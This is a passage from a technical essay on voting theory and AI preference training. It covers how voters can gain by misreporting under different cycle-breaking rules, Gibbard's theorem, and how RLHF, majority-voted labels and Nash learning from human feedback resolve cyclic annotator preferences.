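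But a maximal lottery would still choose E every time, even if E were worth only 15. In one of Brandl and Brandt's examples, 600 of 900 voters rank the Condorcet winner first and 300 rank it last, so the 300 would get their worst result every time the group used the maximal lottery.

Averaging also helps only people who receive many answers. Someone may ask only once in their life whether to stop a medicine, and a good answer to another user doesn't make up for a bad one to them. The commenter who defended anarchy made a related point about elections, that losing is easier to accept if voters can reverse the result later. A developer can later change a model's default, but that doesn't undo an injury caused by an earlier answer.

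When an option carries a small risk of serious harm, drawing separately for each user changes how the risk is spread but not the expected number of people harmed. Suppose a million users ask the medication question, and C seriously harms one in 10,000 of those who receive it, while A and B harm nobody. If the developer draws once for all users, there is a one-third chance that C becomes the default and harms about 100 people; otherwise nobody is harmed. If the model draws afresh for each user, C will almost certainly harm about 33 people. A developer might prefer separate draws to avoid the larger accident, or a single draw for its two-thirds chance of harming nobody.

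## Whether voters can gain by misreporting

So far, everyone has reported their true ranking. A group that understands the voting method may do better by lying, and one simple lie creates a cycle when the true majority preferences have none.

### Creating a cycle on purpose

Suppose 100 voters rank three of the medication behaviours: A (information and advice to see a doctor), B (questions first) and C (information without advice).

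| Voters | True ranking | Reported ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | A, B, C | A, C, B |
| 35 | B, A, C | B, A, C |
| 20 | C, B, A | C, B, A |

If everyone votes honestly, B beats A by 55 to 45 and C by 80 to 20, so B is the Condorcet winner. If the 45 voters who prefer A to B all move B to the bottom of their ballots, a tactic called burying, C beats B by 65 to 35. A still beats C by 80 to 20, and B still beats A by 55 to 45, so the majorities form a cycle with margins of 60 (A over C), 30 (C over B) and 10 (B over A).

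The 45 can't weaken B's win over A, because they already ranked A above B. So if the lie brings A into the Smith set, B is in the set too. Accurate Democracy's *Voting Cycles*, an advocacy page, describes this as somewhat reassuring, since the 45 can't make A the Condorcet winner. But what the 45 gain depends on how the developer then breaks the cycle.

Suppose each of the 45 voters gives A a utility of 1, B a utility of u and C a utility of 0. If they vote honestly, B wins and they get u. If they lie, they get an average of (1 + u)/3 under an even draw, so they gain if u is below one half. Under the maximal lottery they get an average of 0.3 + 0.6u, so they gain if u is below three quarters.

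| Method | Result if the 45 lie | The lie pays if u is |
|---|---|---|
| Even draw from the Smith set | A, B and C 33.3% each | below 0.5 |
| Random voter, Smith set only | A 45%, B 35%, C 20% | below 0.69 |
| Maximal lottery | A 30%, B 60%, C 10% | below 0.75 |
| Ranked pairs, Schulze, Split Cycle | A | any value below 1 |
| Instant runoff within the Smith set | B | never |

Misreporting is more tempting under the maximal lottery than under the even draw because the risk of electing C is only 10 per cent, although A's chance of winning is also smaller. Ranked pairs carries no such risk, because it discards the smallest majority in the cycle, which is B's honest win over A, and elects A.

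The lie fails under instant-runoff voting because C is eliminated first and its 20 ballots transfer to B. But if 20 voters had ranked B first and 35 had ranked C first, B would be eliminated first after the same lie and A would win, even though B would still be the Condorcet winner on honest ballots.

### How risk aversion deters the lie

Suppose that, on some scale of benefit, each of the 45 voters values A at 100, B at 36 and C at 0. For a risk-neutral voter, u is 0.36. A risk-averse voter gives less weight to the gain from 36 to 100, so u is higher.

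| Utility of a result | u | Even draw | Random voter | Maximal lottery | Ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its value (risk-neutral) | 0.36 | Lie | Lie | Lie | Lie |
| Square root of its value | 0.60 | Be honest | Lie | Lie | Lie |
| Cube root | 0.71 | Be honest | Be honest | Lie | Lie |
| Fourth root | 0.77 | Be honest | Be honest | Be honest | Lie |

Risk aversion makes no difference under ranked pairs because a successful lie leads to A for certain. The group still has to organise itself, however. If fewer than 30 of the 45 lie, B still beats C and nothing changes. Ranked pairs elects A only if at least 36 lie, since C's win over B must be larger than B's win over A. Under the maximal lottery, the attempt can easily backfire if too few voters join it. If exactly 31 lie, A's chance is only 3 per cent and C's is 14, so the liars gain only if u is below one sixth.

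Other voters can also respond. Under ranked pairs, the 20 who like C best would get A, their last choice. If 11 of them put B first, C's win over B shrinks to 8 points and B wins again. If the 35 who like B best retaliate by burying A, C beats both A and B, and 80 of the 100 voters get their last choice. Accurate Democracy warns conspirators about this danger.

### Lying to end a real cycle

Voters can also gain by ending a cycle. In the original medication ballots, the cycle reflects voters' true preferences, and ranked pairs chooses A. The 35 voters who rank B first rank A last. If 26 of them rank C first instead, C beats B by 51 to 49 and becomes the Condorcet winner, so the 35 voters get their second choice instead of their third.

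The same lie can benefit these voters under a random draw. If they value B at 1, C at u and A at 0, they prefer a certain win for C to an even draw when u is above one half. They prefer it to the maximal lottery, which gives A a 50 per cent chance, when u is above 0.29. Risk aversion raises u here too, so it encourages lies that end a cycle, although it discourages lies that create one.

### Gibbard's theorem

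A voting method is strategyproof if no voter can get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that a rule that doesn't use chance and has three or more possible winners is strategyproof only if it has a dictator, a voter whose favourite always wins.

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, asked whether adding randomness to a voting method can stop voters from gaining by misreporting. He assumed that voters submit rankings without ties and try to maximise their expected utility. A method fails his test if misreporting could help any voter, under any utilities that fit their true ranking. He proved that every method that passes amounts to a random choice among simpler methods, each of which either uses only one person's ballot or allows only two options to win.

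He gives three examples, and none of them rewards the 45 for burying B:

- **Draw one ballot and adopt its first choice.** This is random ballot. A, B and C have chances of 45, 35 and 20 per cent whether or not the 45 lie.
- **Draw two options and hold a majority vote between them.** With honest ballots, B wins two of the three possible contests and A wins one. If the 45 lie, C replaces B as the winner of one contest, which hurts them.
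- **Flip a coin to decide which of those two methods to use.** Since neither rewards the lie, the coin flip doesn't either.

Gibbard calls these methods unattractive, and the example shows why. Random ballot gives C a 20 per cent chance of winning, although C loses to both A and B by 80 to 20. A majority vote between two randomly chosen options picks A a third of the time, although B beats both A and C.

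If a method must also never pick an option that everyone ranks below another, and there are three or more options, the only strategyproof methods draw a voter at random and pick that voter's favorite. Random ballot is the only one that gives every voter the same chance of being drawn. Even random ballot can leave everyone worse off than a compromise would. For example, three groups might each rank a different option first but all prefer the certainty of a good shared second choice to the random draw. Gibbard proves that a strategyproof method can rule this out only by making one voter a permanent dictator.

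Gibbard's theorem also applies when a vote picks a set of options and a draw then chooses among them, since the ballots still determine each option's probability. In the random-voter draw from the Smith set, drawing a ballot gives nobody a reason to lie, but voters may gain by lying to change which options are in the draw. *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance* (Barbera, 1977) shows that methods which limit the role of chance and respect unanimous preferences are manipulable or dictatorial.

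Random ballot also requires every voter to have a single favourite, but annotators can often report ties. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that no extension of random ballot to preferences with ties is both efficient and strategyproof, even under a much weaker standard of strategyproofness.

### When voters don't know how the cycle will be broken

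Brandt and Lederer reach a more favourable conclusion about the Smith set by changing what voters are assumed to know. In their model, the method produces a set of winners, and one of them is later chosen in a way voters can't predict, such as by a chair's private ranking. A voter prefers one set to another only if it is better however the final choice is made. Under Fishburn's definition, which makes this exact, a voter prefers set X to set Y if they like every option found only in X more than every option in Y, and every option in X more than every option found only in Y.

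By this standard, burying B doesn't help the 45 if the method outputs the Smith set. The lie changes the set from {B} to {A, B, C}, adding not only A but also C, which they like less than B. Ranked pairs still fails, because the lie changes its result from {B} to {A}.

Brandt and Lederer prove that the Smith set is the only method that meets all of these conditions:

- The result depends only on the majority margins.
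- No voter can gain by lying, in Fishburn's sense.
- Copying the whole electorate several times over doesn't change the result.
- Every possible set of options wins under some combination of ballots.

The Smith set also resists misreporting by groups, even if their members' preferences differ. To see part of the reason, suppose a group wants to shrink the Smith set to some of its options, all of which everyone in the group prefers to the rest. Their honest ballots already rank those options above the rest, so lying can't strengthen them in those comparisons. If the smaller set beat every other option on the false ballots, it would already have done so on the true ones.

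This protection holds if the developer first deletes every option that all voters rank below another and then finds the Smith set, but not if the developer deletes those options afterwards. Without ties, the uncovered set is also strategyproof in this sense, but only when there are four or fewer options.

The theorem's weak point is its assumption that voters know nothing about the final choice. A developer that follows good practice will announce the draw in advance. Once the 45 know that A, B and C will each have a one-third chance, they can calculate that they gain by burying B if u is below one half. The theorem is a good reason to prefer the Smith set to other shortlists, but it doesn't show that an announced draw from the set prevents voters from gaining by misreporting.

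### What changes under pairwise comparison

Another way to relax Gibbard's standard is to assume that voters prefer whichever lottery is more likely to give them the better result. The 45 voters then have no reason to bury B when the winner is drawn with equal chances, because the draw is as likely to give them C, which they like less than B, as A, which they like more.

In 1970, Richard Potthoff proposed a rule for three options that chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise draws evenly from all three. When there are no ties, this is the same as an even draw from the Smith set. Brandt and colleagues show that no single voter can gain by lying under this rule if voters judge lotteries by pairwise comparison.

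With four or more options, they prove that no Condorcet-consistent method has this property when the number of voters is odd and at least five. They prove a similar impossibility for methods that treat all voters equally and all options equally, and that never pick a lottery when another would be better for everyone. So the result for three options doesn't extend to the full medication list, at least when refusal can enter the Smith set.

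Voters can manipulate maximal lotteries even with three options. In an example from Brandt and colleagues, relabelled here, two voters rank A, B, C, two rank B, C, A, and one ranks C, A, B. The maximal lottery gives A a 60 per cent chance and the other two 20 per cent each. If one of the voters who rank B, C, A reports C, A, B instead, C gets 60 per cent, A gets 20 and B stays at 20. This shifts 40 percentage points from the voter's last choice to their second choice, so they gain whatever their attitude to risk.

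#### Hoang's results

*Strategy-Proofness of the Randomized Condorcet Voting System* (Hoang, 2017) studies the version of the maximal lottery that counts only which option wins each majority comparison. Hoang also assumes pairwise comparison, but he considers groups of voters who share a ranking as well as single voters. He proves that no such group can gain by lying if there is a Condorcet winner. Among methods that use only the direction of each majority, this is the only one that prevents such gains and always chooses the Condorcet winner when there is one.

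The protection disappears when the lottery depends on the size of the majorities. After burying B, the 45 have a 30 per cent chance of A and a 10 per cent chance of C under the ordinary maximal lottery, so they prefer the result to B even by pairwise comparison. With an odd number of voters, a single voter couldn't do this, because one voter can reverse only a one-vote majority, and the reversed majority is also one vote. A's chance is proportional to that margin, which is the smallest possible, so it can't exceed C's. A large group can create a large false margin and so gain under the maximal lottery.

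Hoang suggests that risk-averse voters would have even less reason to misreport. This is true of a voter for whom the benefit of B is halfway between those of A and C. But a voter who finds B almost as bad as C has a low u, and may gain from burying B even if they dislike risk.

It is harder to prevent groups whose members have different rankings from gaining by misreporting. Hoang proves that no Condorcet-consistent method can prevent this in every case, using seven ballots that rank four options w, x, y and z. These ballots could have arisen in four ways, each with one or two liars and a different Condorcet winner under honest voting. To make the lie pointless when x, y or z was the honest winner, a method must give each of those three a one-third chance and w none. But if w was the honest winner, there are two liars, each of whom prefers two of x, y and z to w. Both gain, because each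 has a two-thirds chance of getting an option they prefer to w.

Hoang's method does better when the true preferences fit on a single line, because no group can then make all its members better off by lying. The 100 voters in the burying example meet this condition, with B between A and C. Fixed rules may still fail. In Hoang's 15-voter example, Schulze's method elects the favourite of seven voters who bury the middle option. Another defence is to publish the line beforehand and reject ballots that don't fit it, which would stop anyone ranking B last. That requires people to agree on the line, which Hoang doubts they will do in politics. Stakeholders who disagree about caution and directness may not agree on one either.

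### How hard it is to find a good lie

Some researchers hope that a successful lie will be too difficult to calculate. In *On the Complexity of Voting Manipulation under Randomized Tie-Breaking*, Obraztsova, Zick and Elkind consider an election where each tied winner is equally likely to be chosen, and one voter knows everyone else's ballot and gives each option a numerical utility. They ask how the time a computer needs to find that voter's best ballot grows with the number of options.

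When ties are broken at random, an algorithm can always quickly find the ballot that gives a voter the best result under plurality and Borda's rule. For minimax, Copeland's rule, instant-runoff voting and ranked pairs, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Under minimax, however, it can be solved quickly if the voter cares only about getting one particular option.

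These results offer almost no protection when there are few options. Three options have only six possible rankings and four have 24, so the voter can try them all. NP-hardness also describes the worst cases and doesn't show that a useful lie is typically hard to find. Finding the one in the burying example took only arithmetic. The bigger obstacles are learning how others will vote and persuading enough allies to join in.

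### Whether staying away can pay

A voting method satisfies participation if no voter can get a better result by abstaining. Hervé Moulin showed in 1988 that deterministic Condorcet-consistent methods can violate this requirement. Theorists call such a violation the no-show paradox.

Voters can also gain by staying away when a random draw settles a cycle. If the 21 newcomers from the earlier example, who rank B first, A second and C third, join the medication vote among those three options, A wins. If they stay away and the draw is even, each option has an equal chance. If they value B at 1, A at u and C at 0, they do better on average by staying away when u is below one half. Under the maximal lottery, they do better by staying away when u is below 0.4.

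By pairwise comparison, however, voting never leaves the newcomers worse off under the maximal lottery. In the example, staying away gives them a 20 per cent chance of something better than A and a 30 per cent chance of something worse. The result holds in every case because the lottery chosen without the newcomers does at least as well among the other voters as the lottery chosen with them. Once the newcomers vote, the lottery chosen with them does at least as well overall, so the newcomers themselves must like it at least as much. The random-voter draw from the Smith set lacks this guarantee. In the example, staying away gives the newcomers a 35 per cent chance of B and only a 25 per cent chance of C, so they do better by not voting.

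Random ballot goes further and rewards every extra voter by raising their favourite's chance of winning, unless it was already certain to win. Brandt and colleagues prove that, with four or more options, no method that treats voters and options equally can always reward voting in this way and also avoid lotteries that everyone would trade for another. When voters judge lotteries by pairwise comparison, maximal lotteries ensure that voting never leaves a voter worse off, though the voter may gain nothing.

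### Annotators and organised stakeholders

Paid annotators would find it hard to bury an option. They would have to care which behaviour the developer adopts, know that B is A's main rival, and expect C to lose to A. An annotator who sees only two replies at a time rarely knows what the other options are or how the developer will combine the judgements. Even an annotator who wants A to win can bury B only when asked to compare B with C. At least 30 of the 45 also had to lie in the same way, which is unlikely among strangers working separately.

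Brandt and Lederer's assumption of ignorance is therefore fairly realistic for annotators. Carelessness and badly designed pay seem more pressing problems. For example, a bonus for agreeing with other annotators gives them a reason to report what they think the majority prefers. That can distort the margins even if no one is trying to influence the model.

Misreporting is easier for stakeholders who sit on a panel, see the whole list and belong to organisations that can coordinate their votes. According to Accurate Democracy, burying is difficult and risky in a large, diverse electorate but easy in a council with a few factions. In its example of a seven-member council, one member creates a three-way cycle by moving the Condorcet winner below another motion, and every majority in the cycle is 4 to 3.

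This can matter even if cycles are rare. Freeman and colleagues point out that strategic voters consider only situations where their own vote could change the outcome, so how a method handles ties can affect how they vote even if ties are rare. The same reasoning applies to cycles. A faction that knows the developer will use ranked pairs has a reason to bury its main rival whenever it can form a large enough bloc, even if the honest ballots would contain no cycle. The faction could learn from a straw poll before the vote which rival to bury and whether it has enough voters to succeed.

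## Training a language model on cyclic preferences

Most developers ask annotators to compare pairs of replies, then train the model to produce more of the kind that annotators prefer, without ever drawing up a table of majorities. If the majorities form a cycle, the training method determines how the model resolves it, even if the developers haven't considered the question.

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

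1. Annotators compare pairs of replies to many prompts.
2. The developer trains a reward model, a network that gives each reply a single score, so that the differences between scores predict the annotators' choices.
3. The developer trains the language model to write replies with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as (the base model).

The result is a policy, meaning the probabilities with which the model gives each reply to a prompt.

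### Why rewards follow the Borda score

The reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of two replies, the predicted share of people who prefer a to b is σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Let p(a, b) be the true share. Training looks for the rewards that minimise the total, over all pairs, of

−p(a, b) × log σ(r(a) − r(b)) − p(b, a) × log σ(r(b) − r(a))

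In the ideal case, the developer knows every true share and can set each reply's reward freely. The rewards then rank the replies by Borda score, which is a reply's average share of support against the others. The proof is short:

1. Raising r(a) slightly changes the term for a and b at the rate σ(r(a) − r(b)) − p(a, b), which is the predicted share minus the true one.
2. At the minimum, these rates add up to zero for each reply. The predicted shares for a, summed over its opponents, therefore equal its true shares summed in the same way.
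3. Add one half to both sides, as if a had tied with itself. The predicted side is now the sum of σ(r(a) − r(z)) over all replies z, including a. This sum depends only on r(a) and rises with it, so a reply with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in the second step to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments.

The table gives the result for the medication ballots. Only differences between rewards matter, so these are scaled to add up to zero.

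| Behaviour | Support, summed over three opponents | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A (information and advice to see a doctor) | 165 | 0.15 |
| B (questions first) | 170 | 0.20 |
| C (information without advice) | 145 | −0.05 |
| D (refusal) | 120 | −0.30 |

B gets the highest reward, although A beats it by 65 to 35. From these rewards, the model predicts that 51 per cent of voters prefer B to A and that 55 per cent prefer A to C. The resulting ranking of B, A, C contradicts two of the three majorities in the cycle, although any ranking has to contradict at least one.

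The third step of training can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour. With the penalty, the best policy gives each reply a probability proportional to its probability under the base model multiplied by e^(βr), where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. If the base model gives the four behaviours equally often, the trained model gives them these shares:

| β | A | B | C | D |
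|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 30% | 23% | 18% |
| 10 | 36% | 59% | 5% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 99.4% | 0% | 0% |

There is some justification for resolving this cycle with the Borda rule. As Halpern and colleagues explain, it rewards broad acceptability, and B has the highest average support. But it can reject an option that most people rank first. In the earlier colour example, three of five people put blue first, but red has the higher Borda score, so RLHF would train the model to answer red.

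The outcome also depends on which replies the developer compares. The calculation above counts every pair equally, but in general a reply's score is its average support against the replies the developer sampled. Suppose 30 per cent of the samples follow A, 30 per cent B, 20 per cent C and 20 per cent D. If two replies of the same kind count as a tie, A scores 54.5 per cent and B 52.5, so A now gets the highest reward even though the voters' preferences haven't changed.

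Real reward models are further from the ideal case because a single network scores every reply, so adjusting it to fit one comparison also changes its predictions for other comparisons. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Luise Ge and colleagues showing that a reward model that computes a weighted sum of fixed features can give one reply a higher reward than another even though every annotator prefers the other.

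### Majority-voted labels

Developers often have several annotators judge each pair and train only on the majority's verdict. The label for A against B records that A won, but not that it had 65 per cent support. As Halpern and colleagues point out, this changes the rule from Borda's to Copeland's, which counts how many comparisons each option wins. Blue wins both of its comparisons in the colour example, so it now gets the highest reward.

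Copeland's rule always puts members of the Smith set first, but A, B and C tie with two wins each. Their rewards are equal, while D's reward falls without limit because D loses every time. The trained model therefore stops refusing (D) but keeps the base model's proportions of A, B and C, which come from the text the base model learned from and not from the annotators' preferences. If the base model gave C nine times as often as A, so will the trained model.

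This assumes panels large enough to identify the majority reliably. If one annotator judges each comparison, the label is that person's vote, and training follows the Borda score again. A random panel of three would favour A over B about 72 per cent of the time, so its labels still partly reflect the size of the majority, and B still has the highest score.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) in 2023. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two replies and estimates the share of people who prefer the first. Because it estimates each pair separately, it can represent a cycle, which a single list of scores can't.

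Training then becomes a game between two policies. Each generates a reply to the same prompt, and a policy's payoff is the share of people who prefer its reply. P(π ≻ π′) denotes the average payoff of policy π against policy π′. The goal of NLHF is to find the π that maximizes the minimum of P(π ≻ π′) over all possible opponents π′.

For a single prompt with a finite list of replies and no penalty, the solution is a maximal lottery. If each person with no preference counts as half a vote for each side, the share who prefer y to y′ is one half plus half the margin. The payoffs of the two games therefore differ only by a constant and a change of scale, which don't affect the best strategy. For the medication question, the solution gives A in 50 per cent of replies, B in 20 per cent and C in 30 per cent.

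Maura-Rivero and colleagues add the half votes because the original formula counts only strict preferences. They also show that the correction is unnecessary if annotators must choose a reply and do so at random when they have no preference. Showing the two replies in random order makes this assumption more plausible.

A language model can write far too many replies for anyone to solve the game directly, so developers use self-play, in which the model's opponent is a copy of itself. Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), which Gokul Swamy and colleagues introduced in 2024, repeats three steps:

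1. Sample several replies to the prompt from the current model.
2. Score each reply by the average share of people who prefer it to the others in the sample.
3. Use the scores as rewards in an ordinary reinforcement-learning update.

At the end, the method returns an even mixture of all the versions it has produced.

The score in the second step is a Borda score against the model's own current replies. Self-play recalculates this score as the model changes, whereas RLHF ranks replies against a fixed set of comparisons. Suppose the model starts by giving A, B and C equally often. B scores 53.3 per cent, A 51.7 and C 45, so B becomes more common. That raises the score of A, which beats B. As A becomes more common, the score of C, which beats A, rises too. When the shares of A, B and C reach 50, 20 and 30 per cent, all three score exactly 50 per cent and refusal scores 40, so no change in the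 shares would raise the model's average score. The shares may keep circling these values instead of settling on them, which is a good reason to return a mixture of versions of the model instead of only the last one.

### A test with three colours

Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared RLHF with SPO on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They prompted the model to name its favourite colour among red, blue and green (or just red and blue, in one test) by completing a sentence with one word. To create each of 2,048 comparisons, they picked two colours at random, then picked a simulated voter and recorded which colour that voter preferred.

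| Simulated voters | RLHF | SPO |
|---|---|---|
| Two rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Almost always red | Almost always blue |
| The same voters, without green | Almost always blue | Almost always blue |
| Three voters whose rankings form a cycle | One colour every time | About a third each |

The first two rows confirm that RLHF can reject a majority's first choice, and that it does so here only because green is on the list, even though everyone prefers red to green. In the cycle, the three colours should have equal rewards, but chance variation in training gave one a slightly higher reward. RLHF then always chose that colour, which was green in the reported run.

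The experiment shows that the theory works in a very simple case, but it avoids most of the difficulties of real training. SPO used the share of voters who preferred each colour, taken directly from the data, so it didn't have to learn a preference model. Neither method had a penalty for moving away from the base model. Each test used a single prompt with two or three possible answers, so the results can't show whether SPO would handle new prompts or long replies.

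The cycle was also symmetrical, which makes an even split hard to interpret. Maura-Rivero and colleagues made a tenth of each SPO training batch an even sample of the three colours, and they increased a setting that rewards varied output. Both changes make an even split more likely, but they can't be the whole explanation, since SPO still settled on blue in the other two tests. A cycle with margins of 30, 50 and 20 points would have been a stricter test, because the correct shares would have been unequal. It would also have distinguished a maximal lottery from an even draw, two methods that give the same result in a symmetrical cycle.

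Maura-Rivero and colleagues also cite two earlier studies that used real text. Both trained models to summarise, using a dataset of human preferences between summaries, and used Google's PaLM 2 model to judge the results. In the first, by Munos and colleagues, preference models matched human ratings more often than reward models did, and an NLHF method called Nash-MD did better than RLHF. In the second, by Daniele Calandriello and colleagues, a related method called Online IPO also did better than RLHF. These results suggest that such methods can work on real text. But the scores measure only how good the summaries were by PaLM 2's standards, and don't show whether the model divided its replies correctly when human majorities formed a cycle.

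### Which payoffs keep the model inside the Smith set

Liu and colleagues prove that, when there are no ties and no penalty, every solution of the NLHF game gives probability only to replies in the Smith set. (This also holds with ties, by the earlier argument about maximal lotteries, if each tie counts as half a win.) The model always gives the Condorcet winner as its reply if there is one, and otherwise at least three replies have positive probability.

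Liu and colleagues describe the second case as preserving minority preferences, which seems too generous. In the medication example, the 40 voters who rank refusal first never get a refusal. If 51 per cent of people prefer X to Y, a model that can give only those two replies always gives X. NLHF mixes replies because majority preferences conflict with one another, and it doesn't help a minority that is simply outvoted.

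Shi and colleagues asked which other payoffs would have the same properties. Suppose a reply that a share t of people prefer earns a payoff of g(t), on a scale where a tie earns zero. Ordinary NLHF uses g(t) = t − 1/2. They find the exact conditions for three properties:

| Property | Condition for t below one half | Condition for t above one half |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives a Condorcet winner | g(t) is negative | g(t) is zero or more |
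| Also mixes replies whenever there is no Condorcet winner | g(t) is negative | g(t) is at least as large as the loss for 1 − t |
| Always stays inside the Smith set | g(t) is negative | g(t) exactly equals the loss for 1 − t |

The conditions for the last two properties assume that the payoff doesn't jump at one half.

Staying inside the Smith set requires wins and losses to balance. Suppose, for example, that a developer counts each loss double, perhaps out of caution. Three options form a cycle with margins of 30 points, and a fourth loses to each of them by 4 points. Against an even draw from the cycle, each member of the cycle earns (0 + 30 − 60)/3 = −10 on average. The fourth option never earns less than −8, because its 4-point losses count double. The solution is therefore to always choose the fourth option, even though it loses every comparison. This payoff still selects a Condorcet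 winner when there is one, so a developer who tested only that property wouldn't notice the problem.

Balanced payoffs can still lead to different probabilities, so choosing one that respects the Smith set doesn't decide how the model should divide its replies within it. Shi and colleagues show that the log-odds, g(t) = log(t/(1 − t)), also keep the solution inside the set. For the medication question, this payoff gives A 52 per cent, B 19 and C 29, close to the ordinary lottery.

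These results matter because a learned preference model is never perfectly accurate, and its errors can change the payoffs. If it estimates that 65 per cent prefer A to B, it should estimate that 35 per cent prefer B to A when given the replies in the opposite order. Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use don't guarantee this, so training with them may lead outside the Smith set. A developer can make the estimates add up to 100 per cent by running the model in both orders, subtracting the second estimate from 100 per cent, and averaging the result with the first.

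Balance doesn't help if the preference model gets a majority wrong. In the medication example, C beats A by 60 to 40. If the preference model estimated that only 49 per cent preferred C, A would appear to be the Condorcet winner, and a perfectly trained language model would give A every time. Shi and colleagues treat the estimate as a function of the true share, which is convenient for proofs. But a real network's errors can differ between pairs even when the true shares are the same.

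### Matching a target distribution

Some researchers would rather the model's replies reflect the distribution of opinion. If 51 per cent of people prefer X to Y, the model would give X in 51 per cent of replies and Y in 49. Jiancong Xiao and colleagues call this preference matching. With more than two replies, they assume that the Bradley–Terry model holds and make each reply's probability proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. Without a penalty term, neither RLHF nor NLHF does this, because the Bradley–Terry model always ranks the replies and both methods put all the probability on the top-ranked one.

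Shi and colleagues prove that no game of a certain kind can achieve preference matching. They assume that:

- the payoff for a reply against itself is a fixed constant;
- the payoff for one reply against another is a smooth function of the ratio between their target probabilities;
- neither the constant nor the function depends on the target or on the number of possible replies.

Under these conditions, no payoff works for every target that gives each reply a positive probability. For some of these targets, the game has either a different solution or more than one solution.

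The theorem is a serious obstacle when a model writes free text, but not when it chooses from a short list. Shi and colleagues give a payoff that works if the developer knows the number of possible replies, n. A reply i earns −q(j)/q(i) against a different reply j, and n − 1 against itself, where q is the target distribution. Nobody knows n for all the replies a language model could write, but for a list of four behaviours, n is 4. Xiao and colleagues also achieve matching by changing the RLHF objective, which avoids the game.

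Choosing the target is harder. When majorities form a cycle, no set of Bradley–Terry rewards fits them, and Shi and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to define preference matching for such cases. A developer could use first choices as the target, but the model would then refuse in 40 per cent of its replies to the medication question. No method can satisfy both preference matching and Condorcet consistency.

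### How much benefit a method can lose

Halpern and colleagues also survey work by Paul Gölz and colleagues on how far a trained model can fall short of the greatest possible average benefit. Gölz and colleagues assume that each annotator values every reply at some number between 0 and 1. An annotator who values two replies at u and v chooses the first with probability σ(η(u − v)), where a larger η means more consistent choices. With η = 10, the annotator chooses the first reply 73 per cent of the time if the values are 0.6 and 0.5, and more than 99 per cent of the time if they are 1 and 0.5.

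Even if we know the vote shares exactly, we can't tell from them which reply is better on average. Suppose X is worth 0.3 more than Y to 55 per cent of people, and Y is worth 1 more than X to the other 45 per cent. With η = 10, X wins by about 52 to 48. But Y gives people 0.285 more benefit on average, because its supporters care much more.

Gölz and colleagues measure the possible loss by distortion, the highest possible average benefit divided by the average benefit the method delivers, in the worst case that fits the vote shares. When η is large and there is no penalty, the bounds are:

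| Method | Distortion in the worst case |
|---|---|
| RLHF | At least about η, and at most a constant times η² |
| NLHF | At most about η/2 |
| Any method that uses one comparison per annotator | At least about η/2 |

NLHF therefore has the best possible guarantee of this kind, and RLHF's is at least twice as bad. This is a good argument for NLHF even if one doesn't care about majorities. But the guarantee is weak. If η is 10, a distortion of η/2 means the model might deliver only about a fifth of the best possible benefit. If annotators always choose the reply they prefer, however slight the preference, η is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

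Asking each annotator for more comparisons may help more than changing the training method. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions about how people value replies, two comparisons per annotator are enough to work out how common each set of values is. A developer could then maximise average benefit directly, or give more weight to the people who would be worst off.

### What the penalty does to the guarantees

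Developers rarely train without a penalty for moving away from the base model. In NLHF, the usual penalty is a number τ multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Both players pay it. The game then has exactly one solution, in which each reply's probability is proportional to

(its probability under the base model) × e^(s/τ)

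where s is the share of people who prefer that reply to the trained model's own replies. The exponential is never zero, so every reply the base model can give keeps some probability, including replies outside the Smith set. Strictly speaking, any penalty breaks both Smith consistency and Condorcet consistency. Liu and colleagues prove their results for the limit in which τ shrinks to zero, and argue that τ is typically small in practice.

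Whether τ is small enough depends on the base model and the margins. Suppose the base model sometimes refuses the medication question and otherwise gives A, B and C in the ratio 50:20:30. Training keeps this ratio, and s is 0.1 higher for each of the three answers than for refusal. Training therefore multiplies the odds of refusal by e^(−0.1/τ).

| τ | Refusals if the base model refuses 40% of the time | Refusals if it refuses 99% of the time |
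|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 97% |
| 0.05 | 8% | 93% |
| 0.02 | 0.4% | 40% |
| 0.01 | 0.003% | 0.4% |

With τ = 0.02, the penalty hardly matters if the base model refuses 40 per cent of the time, but a very cautious base model would still refuse 40 per cent of the time after training. Narrow majorities have even less effect. If A, B and C each beat refusal by 2 points instead of 20, training with the same τ would cut the odds of refusal by only about 40 per cent.

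The penalty thus gives some weight to whatever the base model has learned. Maura-Rivero and colleagues compare a pretrained model to random ballot, except that people who wrote more of the training text are more likely to be drawn. The comparison is loose, since most of that text doesn't answer the prompt, but it shows why a developer shouldn't treat the base model as neutral. The model learned from a very unequal sample of writers.

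The penalty weakens the distortion guarantee. Gölz and colleagues prove that NLHF still has the best possible bound, but only in comparison with policies that are no further from the base model than its own solution. If the base model refuses almost every time, those policies may refuse very often too. NLHF can then do well in the comparison without producing a good model.

### Approximate solutions and unlimited replies

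The consistency theorems describe exact solutions, but training only approximates them. A policy can be nearly unbeatable and still give the wrong reply every time. If X beats Y by 51 to 49, a model that always answers Y wins at least 49 per cent of comparisons against any opponent, one point below the best possible result. A developer who checks only the win rate could easily miss that the model never gives the Condorcet winner.

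Self-play can also go wrong if the developer releases a single version of the model. SPO returns a mixture of all its versions, which is awkward to run, and the last version alone may produce far too much of whichever behaviour was rising when training stopped. Lowering the sampling temperature, as developers often do, also distorts the shares of each behaviour because it makes likely words even more likely. If the first word determined the behaviour, halving the temperature would change shares of 50, 20 and 30 per cent to about 66, 11 and 24.

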